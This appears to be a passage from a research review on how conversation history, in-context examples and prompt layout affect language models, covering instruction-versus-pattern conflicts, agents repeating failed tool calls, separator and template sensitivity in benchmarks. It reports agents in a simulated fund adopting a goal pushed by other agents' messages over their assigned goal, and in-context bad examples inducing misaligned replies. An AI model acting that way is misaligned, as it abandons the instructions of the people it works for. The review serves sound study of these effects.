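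Hermes-4's written reasoning shows some of the ways it still failed. In one "USA" trial, it identified the earlier "EU" replies as mistakes, concluded that it should answer "USA", and then answered "EU". In a translation trial, the user asked for Russian, but the earlier turns contained 43 French translations, and Hermes-4 reasoned that the user must have meant French.

Camassa and Shiller also compared three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The first was trained only on example conversations, the second also on pairs of better and worse replies, and the third also on tasks with answers that a program can check. After one contradicting turn, training on pairs of replies raised compliance from 43% to 85% on fixed phrases and from 30% to 94% on full tasks. The final stage did not raise compliance further.

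But on fixed phrases, all three versions had fallen to zero by 16 turns. Preference training made OLMo better at ignoring a single bad example, but not at resisting a long run of them. The later of the two Llama models resisted long runs better. After 50 turns, it followed fixed-phrase instructions 95% of the time, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1, although the two releases may differ in several ways.

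### Can models predict what they will do?

In a separate set of fixed-phrase trials, Camassa and Shiller asked each model, just before the last question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time. Always predicting the pattern would have been right 73.2% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash always predicted the pattern and was right every time. Llama 3.3 predicted in 13.8% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but it followed it in 93.1%.

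Asking a model to predict its behaviour also changed that behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. These changes largely cancel out across the 13 models. The average drop calculated from the paper's table is 0.6 points, but the paper's text reports 2.6.

### How artificial is the test?

A real user who asked for Russian and got French 43 times would complain, but the user in these trials simply asks the next question. This is some evidence that French is acceptable. So Hermes-4's conclusion was not absurd, and some of the low scores may reflect a reasonable guess about what the user wants.

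Camassa and Shiller partly tested this by telling six models that the earlier replies were forced and that the forcing would eventually stop. On the "USA" task, compliance rose in five of the six by 4 to 40 points, with the largest rise in Gemma-3-12B, from 14% to 54%. Being told where the replies came from evidently helped some models, but most of the five were still far from full compliance.

Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. With 15 trials at each of several lengths, a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, though Camassa and Shiller attribute it to the small sample. The hint did not specify when the forced replies would end, so Llama may have treated "EU" as still required.

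They acknowledge that the setting is artificial and leave open whether the same factors matter in ordinary use. Agents, models that carry out a task by calling tools over many steps, provide a more natural test because their own earlier actions stay in the conversation.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

When a tool call fails, most agent software adds the call and its error message to the conversation and asks the model to continue. The error message gives the model a reason not to repeat the call, but the call itself is an example the model can copy. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured both effects in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

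Gumaan compared the probability of writing the failed call in three contexts: before the attempt, after the call with its error message, and after the call with a neutral acknowledgement. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{error}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{error}}}{p_{\text{neutral}}}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the conversation, and the second is the effect of the error message showing that it failed. The total was positive for every model, so recording the failure made the same call more likely. The call's presence accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message slightly raised the probability of repeating a tool call but slightly lowered it in a second test where models repaired programs.

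The average probability of the failed call, among four candidate calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most probable token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, up from none. The rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the larger ones.

A "do not repeat" instruction barely changed the probability of repeating the call. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase in that probability. This supports Camassa and Shiller's finding that text in the conversation can outweigh an instruction about it.

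A record of its own failures can still help an agent avoid repeating them. Gumaan made the failed calls shown to the models by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to write them anyway, and seeing them could hardly lower that chance. An agent's own mistakes, however, are calls it was already inclined to make. When Gumaan let a 500-million-parameter model act freely, 31% of its failed actions repeated an earlier failure. Deleting each failed call from the conversation raised that to 80%, because the model then saw the same context as before and made the same choice.

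Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, found the same benefit from records in a larger model. They took 300 points in the middle of Qwen3-8B's tasks and either kept or removed the record of its latest completed call. The model immediately repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. However, even with its full history available, Qwen3-8B made at least one redundant call in 29.0% of whole tasks.

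Larger commercial models can have this problem too. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two datasets when it chose one call at a time. When a search tool used only its top result, the share on one of them rose to 66.9%. Planning all calls in advance lowered that to 13.9%. Other models repeated themselves much less. On a third dataset, the rate was 10.0% for Gemini-3-Flash and 3.2% for GPT-5-mini. The study did not test whether copying caused the repeats, and a model may also retry a call because it fails to generate a better one.

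### Errors and goals carried over from earlier turns

Errors in earlier replies can also make a model less accurate, even when they don't give it a specific answer to copy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns, then replaced a chosen share of their earlier answers with wrong ones. They scored each addition separately, so one wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

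Very large models without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were also affected. Qwen3 models with reasoning were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. This is consistent with Camassa and Shiller's experiment, in which reasoning led to large gains.

A more realistic version of the conflict arises when one agent takes over another's work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated investment fund to maximise profit, while messages from others urged them to favour the environment. Nearly all of the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps when they started from scratch. But when the models took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted towards environmental investments, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift, while GPT-5.1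 and GPT-5-mini returned to the profit goal.

Menon and colleagues ran each experiment only 10 times in the investment fund and 5 times in a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room. The effect was weaker in the emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over under the same kind of pressure. A history that contradicts the instruction can therefore mislead an agent in a plausible setting, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

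If models treat their own past replies as examples, shortening the history should sometimes help. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that regularly clearing older turns raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. As the history grew, the model's attention to its own replies increased, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. These results are consistent with imitation but don't prove it, since shorter prompts can be easier for other reasons.

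Ordinary chats show a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier assistant replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries. GPT-5 often judged the next reply to be as good or better. In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. When the model's earlier code was included in its input, it carried over a setting that was wrong for the new method. But removing the whole history made replies much worse, so earlier turns also contain information the model needs.

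### One sentence against a definition

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another. Their example redefines "letter" as "mouse" and asks the model to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Over 870 such pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

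They then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the question, without saying how it was related to either.

| Inserted sentence | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the new meaning | almost none |
| An ordinary sentence about a letter | "letter" becomes less likely but usually stays ahead |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | "mouse" becomes the likelier answer again |
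| A sentence with "mouse" where "letter" would normally be | "mouse" becomes the likelier answer again |

The same sentences had little effect without an instruction to redefine a word. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model combines the instruction with later evidence about how the word is used, rather than applying the instruction as a fixed rule.

Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that models tend to favour words they have just seen, and both sentences that reversed the answer contain "mouse". This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sentences hardly changed the answers when the instruction was absent. Another limitation is that the instruction was about how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word the model produced. The study covers one model from 2024, so it shows that a single sentence can have this effect but not how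 common the effect is.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Bad examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated requests. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, gave models from the Gemini, Kimi K2, Grok and Qwen families examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area, then asked them harmless questions about other subjects. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of replies were misaligned, depending on the model and the area. The effect appeared with as few as two examples.

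Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning did not reliably protect them. Camassa and Shiller, by contrast, found that reasoning greatly improved compliance in both models they tested. This may be because their models had an explicit instruction to check their answers against, whereas a harmless question on a new subject conflicts less obviously with the examples.

Afonin and colleagues propose that the examples create a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to continue in line with the context. To test this, they instructed the model to prioritize one or the other. Misaligned replies became less common when the model was told to prioritize safety and more common when it was told to prioritize following the context. The increase is more informative, because a safety reminder could reduce misaligned replies whatever their cause.

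## How much do separators, spacing and layout change the results?

The layout of a prompt can change a model's score even when the instruction, the demonstrations and their order stay the same. With models from 2023, two equivalent layouts sometimes scored more than 70 points apart. Some such gaps come from how testers score the answers. In a 2026 test of newer models, most differences between layouts were only a few points, but a few combinations of model and layout failed badly.

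### How FormatSpread measures the effect

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a method for testing many layouts of the same prompt. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Email", a separator such as a colon and a space, and the text itself. A small grammar allows changes only to the descriptor's capitalization, the separator, the spacing between fields, and the style of option labels, such as (A) or [I]. It does not allow new words, so "EMAIL - " is equivalent to "Email: " but "Message: " is not. Further rules exclude layouts that people would be unlikely to write.

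The format spread is the best score minus the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Here $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with layout $p_i$. Suppose a company tries three layouts on its support emails:

| Layout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| `Email: <text>`, then `Label:` on a new line | 84% |
| `EMAIL: <text>`, then `LABEL:` on a new line | 79% |
| `Email - <text> \|\| Label -` on one line | 71% |

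The spread, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest scores across the three layouts, is 13 points. Adding a fourth layout could increase the spread but never reduce it, so a spread over 10 layouts is not directly comparable with one over 300.

Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to estimate the accuracy of the best and worst layouts. Suppose one layout has given 8 right answers out of 10 and another 3 out of 10. For each layout, the program draws a plausible accuracy at random from a range that narrows as results come in, then tests the next batch of questions with the layout that got the highest draw. That is usually the first layout, but sometimes it is the second, which gives that layout another chance if its early results were unlucky. The program uses half its budget to find the best layout this way and the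 other half to find the worst, by picking the lowest draw.

Sclar and colleagues tested different prompt layouts on LLaMA-2, Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. With ten layouts per task, the open models had a median spread of 7.5 points, and the largest spread was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. The often-quoted 76-point figure comes from one task on one model from 2023, so the medians are a better guide, even to the models of that time.

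Layout also affected which model came out ahead. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would reverse the lead by at least as much.

### Thirty separators

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between demonstrations. They tried 30, including a newline, a comma, a hash sign and a question mark. They put the demonstrations and the question in a single user message. The table gives the spread in points on MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions) and ARC-Challenge (the harder ARC science questions).

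| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The paper's summary gives 23.5 for Qwen on MMLU, but its full results include a lower score with the dollar sign. Su and colleagues describe the effect on ARC as similar to the others, though it was much smaller. The larger Llama model was no more robust than the smaller one on CommonsenseQA.

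A newline or an exclamation mark usually worked well, and a question mark was often the worst choice. But GPT-4o scored 61.0% on MMLU with an exclamation mark, below its average of 69.3%. Its scores ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. Most of that gap comes from the question mark, the colon and the exclamation mark. With the other 27 separators, GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79%.

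Su and colleagues conclude that a tester can put any model in the lead by changing the separator. Their full MMLU results support this only if each model can use a different separator. When Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B all use the same one, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five, so Llama never leads. The separator can therefore change the order of two close models, but it doesn't make the ranking arbitrary.

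Su and colleagues also looked for a cause, with a task where the prompt lists key-value pairs and the model has to look up one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Compared with a space, a newline raised the score of the right key by 25% relative to the other keys, which they interpret as attention moving to the relevant example. Their method, feature ablation, removes parts of the input and measures how the output changes. It therefore shows that the right key had more influence on the answer, but it doesn't directly show that attention heads caused this. A space is also an unusually poor separator, because the text inside the examples may contain spaces too.

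### Naming the separator in the prompt

Naming the separator in the prompt might help if the model has trouble seeing where one example ends. Su and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence saying that the examples were "separated by" the character used. The results here cover all 30 separators and come from the paper's full results, because its summary table swaps the two MMLU rows.

| Model and benchmark | Average, not named | Average, named | Spread, not named | Spread, named |
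|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7% | 63.9% | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.7% | 83.1% | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The average rose in every case, including on ARC. Su and colleagues call this greater robustness, but the spread across separators measures robustness more directly, and it did not always fall. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the spread grew from 29 points to 46 because some separators gained far more than others.

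Part of the gain may also be unrelated to the separator. On CommonsenseQA, the added sentence also introduced the multiple-choice questions and answers, and the instructions for reproducing the test suggest that the original prompt had no such introduction. On MMLU, the new sentence replaced an existing introduction, so Qwen's 14-point gain there is the best evidence that naming the separator can help.

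### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Option labels are another part of the layout that shouldn't affect the answer. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same questions with options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. The prompt told the model to reply with only the label, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly. They also used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and measured how often the reply was one of the permitted labels.

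| Labels | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Valid label, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 42.2% | 22.3% | 51.2% |
| Numbers | 63.1% | 35.5% | 98.8% |
| Roman numerals | 32.6% | 20.2% | 44.1% |

Most of the difference comes from how often the models gave a valid label, shown in the last column. With Roman numerals, Llama-3.1-70B gave a valid label in only 10.6% of its MMLU-Pro replies, and about three-quarters of those were right. With numbers, every reply was valid and 53% were right. The questions that got a valid Roman numeral may have been easier, but there is no sign here that the labels made the model worse at the subject matter. The pattern is even clearer in the two Phi-3 models, which scored about 64% on MMLU with numbers and almost zero with letters because they hardly ever replied with a letter alone.

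Three demonstrations in the right format raised the average share of valid replies to 58.2% for letters and 56.1% for Roman numerals. Neither change was statistically significant across the 20 models, but the effect differed greatly between models. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 10.6% to 83.2% valid Roman numerals, while Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 84.7% to 74.4% valid letters.

Lim and Lim also compared five tuned models with their base versions, with and without demonstrations. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five. All the models ran in compressed 4-bit form, and the 70-billion-parameter ones answered only 5% of the questions, so individual figures may differ for the full models.

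### Is the scoring to blame?

If models often give correct answers in the wrong form, a better scorer should remove much of the sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and how they asked for the answer.

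Researchers usually score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. This can give the wrong result when the template requires a reply that begins with something else. In one of the 12 templates, the instruction was to reply with "I have chosen option" and then the choice. A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the probability of an immediate "A" or "B" is poor evidence of what it would have chosen.

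Hua and colleagues rescored the answers using Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the correct answer and the full reply. Under the original scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means two templates rank the models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The older scoring method was available only for the four open models.

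| Benchmark | Probabilities, four models | Judge, same four | Judge, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison. The last column adds three commercial models, and models are easier to rank consistently when some are clearly stronger than others. On GPQA, the correlation among the four open models is 0.50, so their order depends quite a lot on the template.

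A judge isn't always necessary, since on the MATH problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave the same correlation as the judge, 0.96. The judge also improved results for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, reducing the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring.

### Which results does this explain?

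The argument explains much of Lim and Lim's result. Many models answered with a number when the prompt asked for a letter. When Lim and Lim accepted numbers too, the count of models with more than 80% valid replies rose from 7 to 13. A judge that knew the options would presumably have accepted "2" in place of "B". But the prompt asked for only the letter, so "2" still fails to follow the instruction, even if marking it wrong is an artefact in a test of knowledge.

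GPT-4o's score of 33% with a question mark may well be the result of a scoring failure. Su and colleagues could not get probabilities for GPT-4o, so they used a text pattern to find the answer letter in its replies. They had already rewritten the pattern once because the original missed answers, and they don't report how many replies the new one failed to match.

For the open models, they apparently compared probabilities. Hua and colleagues' explanation applies less well here, because the separator doesn't change what the model is supposed to write, though it could still make a bare letter a less natural way to begin the reply. The same uncertainty applies to FormatSpread, which mostly ranked the permitted answers by probability, and to Li and Ni's comparison of demonstrations as text and as turns. Using a judge to score the full replies from those experiments would show how much of each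 effect remains.

Hua and colleagues' human check shows that better scoring does not remove the sensitivity to templates. Three people marked Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC questions, 68% of the MATH questions and only 52% of the GPQA questions. So on nearly half of the GPQA questions, whether the model got the answer right depended on the template. Random sampling cannot be the reason, because the model always chose its most probable token.

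Both findings can be true because, as in the example of the hundred support emails, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, argues that comparing probabilities can hide sensitivity. The model is scored as correct as long as the correct option stays slightly more probable than the others, even if the text it would write changes a great deal. In Sadrieh's tests, the gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with probabilities than with the overlap measure ROUGE-L. Part of the larger gap may come from ROUGE-L, since it penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Still, the two studies together suggest that probability scoring exaggerates sensitivity when the template asks for a reply that doesn't start with the label, and can understate it when the options are easy to rank.

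### Many rules on newer models

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The first experiment asked for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, such as an exact closing sentence and an exact number of paragraphs. The rest required or prohibited particular words. A program checked every rule instead of a judge, which left little room for scoring artefacts.

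Eliav wrote the rules in four layouts (markdown, plain text, prose and a table), put them in either the system message or the user message, and ran 20 trials of each combination. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule, averaged over layouts and placements.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
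| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

No layout prevented this decline. Eliav calls it a hard floor, but a model that scores zero may still be following most of the rules. A model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time.

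For the effects of layout and placement, Eliav used the share of individual rules that the models obeyed. These are the differences in points with 160 rules:

| Model | Markdown minus plain text | User message minus system message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.2 | no clear difference |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.8 | −8.7 |
| Qwen 27B | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 35B | −4.8 | +5.1 |

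Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text. The most consistent difference was for Qwen 35B, which did better with plain text at five of the six rule counts.

For four of the five models, placing the rules in the system message or the user message mattered more than writing them in markdown or plain text, though only barely for Qwen 35B. Claude Haiku and Qwen 35B obeyed more rules when they were in the user message, while Gemini and Qwen 27B obeyed more when they were in the system message. The design isolates the effect of the message's role fairly well, because the rules came before the essay request in both cases and the system message was otherwise empty.

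The smaller placement effects are less certain than the paper suggests. Each placement had 80 essays per model at 160 rules, which is too few to detect a difference of 1.8 points unless every rule counts as a separate observation. Rules within one essay are not independent, since a single essay may break many at once. Qwen 27B's difference could easily be due to chance, but those for Claude Haiku and Gemini are harder to dismiss as chance.

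Layout also affected Gemini more than the other four models. With 80 rules, Gemini's compliance was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table than when they were in plain text. For the other models, these differences were at most 2.5 points. Eliav read the affected replies and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like Gemini's internal check of the rules. This is still a failure for users, but it seems to come from how Gemini separates its reasoning from its reply, not from an inability to read tables.

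### Layout in very long prompts

Eliav's second experiment asked for facts from a long document about invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so the models could not know the answers from training. It came in the same four layouts and in lengths from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly in every layout. Differences appeared only beyond that:

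| Model and length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |

Plain text was by far the worst layout for Claude Haiku at 128,000 tokens but the best for Claude Sonnet at 512,000. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so one question accounts for 5 points, and Gemini's differences between layouts may mean little. The small number of questions can't explain Claude Haiku's 48-point gap.

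The lengths in the table are nominal. Markdown, prose and tables used 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text for the same facts, so the longest plain-text document had about 374,000 tokens and the longest table-format document about 512,000. Claude Sonnet may have done better with plain text at that level partly because the document was shorter. Length cannot explain Claude Haiku's result, because Haiku did worst with plain text, the shortest version.

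Many of the wrong answers were refusals. Three-quarters of Claude Sonnet's errors with markdown at the greatest length were replies that it didn't have enough information. When the question contained a false statement, refusals also became more common with length, rising from 0% to 90% for Claude Haiku between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens, and from 15% to 79% for Claude Sonnet between 2,000 and 512,000. The models almost never agreed with the false statement, and they never invented a fact that was missing from the document. So the layout partly affected whether a model answered at all, as well as whether it could find the fact.

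### Factual questions and opinions

A factual question, unlike an opinion question, has a right answer that can keep a model's response stable when the layout changes. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of question on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, using three sets of factual questions and three surveys of political views and values. It measured consistency, the share of prompt variants that gave the model's most common answer to a question. For example, if eight of ten layouts lead to "agree", the consistency is 0.8.

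| Change to the prompt | Factual | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Separators, spacing, capitals and field layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| All changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Changing the layout affected the answers more than paraphrasing the instruction did, and it affected answers to opinion questions much more than answers to factual ones. Kamal and colleagues translated labels such as "1" back to "A" before comparing answers, so rigid label matching cannot explain these differences. They conclude that one reply to a survey question is weak evidence that a model holds any stable view.

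The figures for option order may be less reliable, because the paper describes how it translated substituted labels back to the original options but not whether it did the same after reordering the options. If it compared letters, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent whenever that option's letter changed. The consistency below 0.5 on factual questions makes this plausible.

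### Testing and combining several layouts

The simplest remedy is to test several layouts and report the range, as Sclar and colleagues recommend. The company with three layouts would report 71% to 84% instead of just 84%. Reporting the range keeps readers from mistaking a lucky layout for a better model, though it doesn't improve the model itself. If the company then adopts the best layout, it should measure the accuracy on new emails, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

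Another option is to run the same question through several layouts and take the most common answer. If three layouts were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Real layouts share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, and each question would take three runs. Rewording the request can also help. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduced the variation in code generation scores by 40.7% with a program that rewrites requests using more specific terms and explicit directions.

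### Training models to ignore the layout

Su and colleagues tried to remove this sensitivity by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on conversations with randomly varied separators. They report that this failed, but there was little room for improvement, since after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data the spread over the 30 separators was only 1.2 points on MMLU and about 2 on the other two benchmarks. They don't give the spread before fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning may have removed a large effect, or this model may never have had one.

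Sadrieh tested training more thoroughly, on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each of the 48 training datasets came with several human-written templates, which differed in wording as well as layout. The 11 test datasets were of kinds not in the training data. Mixing all the templates at random raised the average ROUGE-L score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training with a single template, but it did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more consistent.

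One possible reason is that different templates change the same weights in opposite directions. In the smaller Llama model, this happened between at least two templates for 57% of the weights. Ordinary training averages these updates, so they partly cancel. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20% of each template's updates. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the updates in that direction. If three templates produce updates of +3, +1 and −2 for a weight, the ordinary average is about +0.7, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.

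On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, Prompt-TIES and a variant that discards updates at random roughly halved the variation between templates on individual questions. The measure excluded questions that a model got wrong with every template, so a model could not look consistent by always failing. On the smaller Llama model, the gain in consistency came with some loss of accuracy.

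The gap between the best and worst templates for a whole dataset changed much less. Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variation on individual questions did not come from some templates being better overall than others. A template that helped with one question hurt another. This matches Hua and colleagues' human check and means choosing the best template cannot fix most of the problem.

The method had no such advantage on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and suspects that updates to these weights cannot be combined one by one in the same way. The larger models were already several times more consistent than the small ones under every training method.

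## What changes when the chat template is removed or replaced?

Removing the chat template improved the scores of instruction-tuned open models in several experiments, even though developers train these models with the template and tell users to keep it. Six models solved more maths problems without it, and eight were better at finding a sentence in a long text. Much of the maths improvement seems to come from the form of the replies. The template also changes how models describe themselves.

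### The basic experiment

A tester keeps the model's weights and the prompt's wording the same and changes only the template, which can be on, off or replaced by another. Without the template, the prompt in the support-email example ends with "Label:", so the most likely next word is a label. With the template, the same text sits inside a user message, and the model writes after an assistant marker. In training, that marker usually came before a full conversational reply, so the model may begin with "This email is about billing".

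If the tester also runs the base model on the plain text, the difference between the base model and the tuned model in its usual format splits into two parts:

$$T_{\text{template}} - B_{\text{plain}} = (T_{\text{plain}} - B_{\text{plain}}) + (T_{\text{template}} - T_{\text{plain}})$$

Here $B$ is the base model's score and $T$ is the tuned model's. The first bracket is the effect of the extra training when the format is fixed, and the second is the effect of the template when the weights are fixed. These effects may depend on each other. A fourth score, for the base model with the template, would help check this, but the markers may mean nothing to a base model.

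The experiment shows how much a behaviour depends on the format, but not which part of the format matters. Turning the template on adds markers and separates "Label:" from the start of the reply. Some templates, including Qwen2.5's, also insert a default system message when the developer supplies none.

### Maths with and without the template

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats while choosing a prompt for *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a study of skipped and repeated layers. The prompt contained an instruction to give only the final answer, in a LaTeX box, and one solved example, "What is 1+1?". Each model answered 200 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with replies limited to 50 tokens.

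| Model | Points lost with template | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.0 | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.0 | 2.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 15.5 | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5 | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 33.5% | 34.0% |

All six models did worse with the template, but the smallest drop was a single question. For Qwen1.5 and the two Qwen2.5 models, the template condition also added a system message, so the template may not be the only cause. Qwen3-32B had the largest drop, and its template condition added no system message.

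The 32-billion-parameter model solves 40% of the problems in one format, so its lower score in the other is more likely due to the 50-token limit than to an inability to do maths. If a model starts explaining its working, it may run out of tokens before it writes its boxed answer, and the scorer then counts the reply as wrong.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ordinary replies with replies whose opening they had prefilled, on 10,000 problems. They kept the template on throughout and used a different wording of the request.

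| Model | Ordinary replies without a box | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 5.1% | 31.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 89.2% | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.4% | 31.2% | 48.8% |
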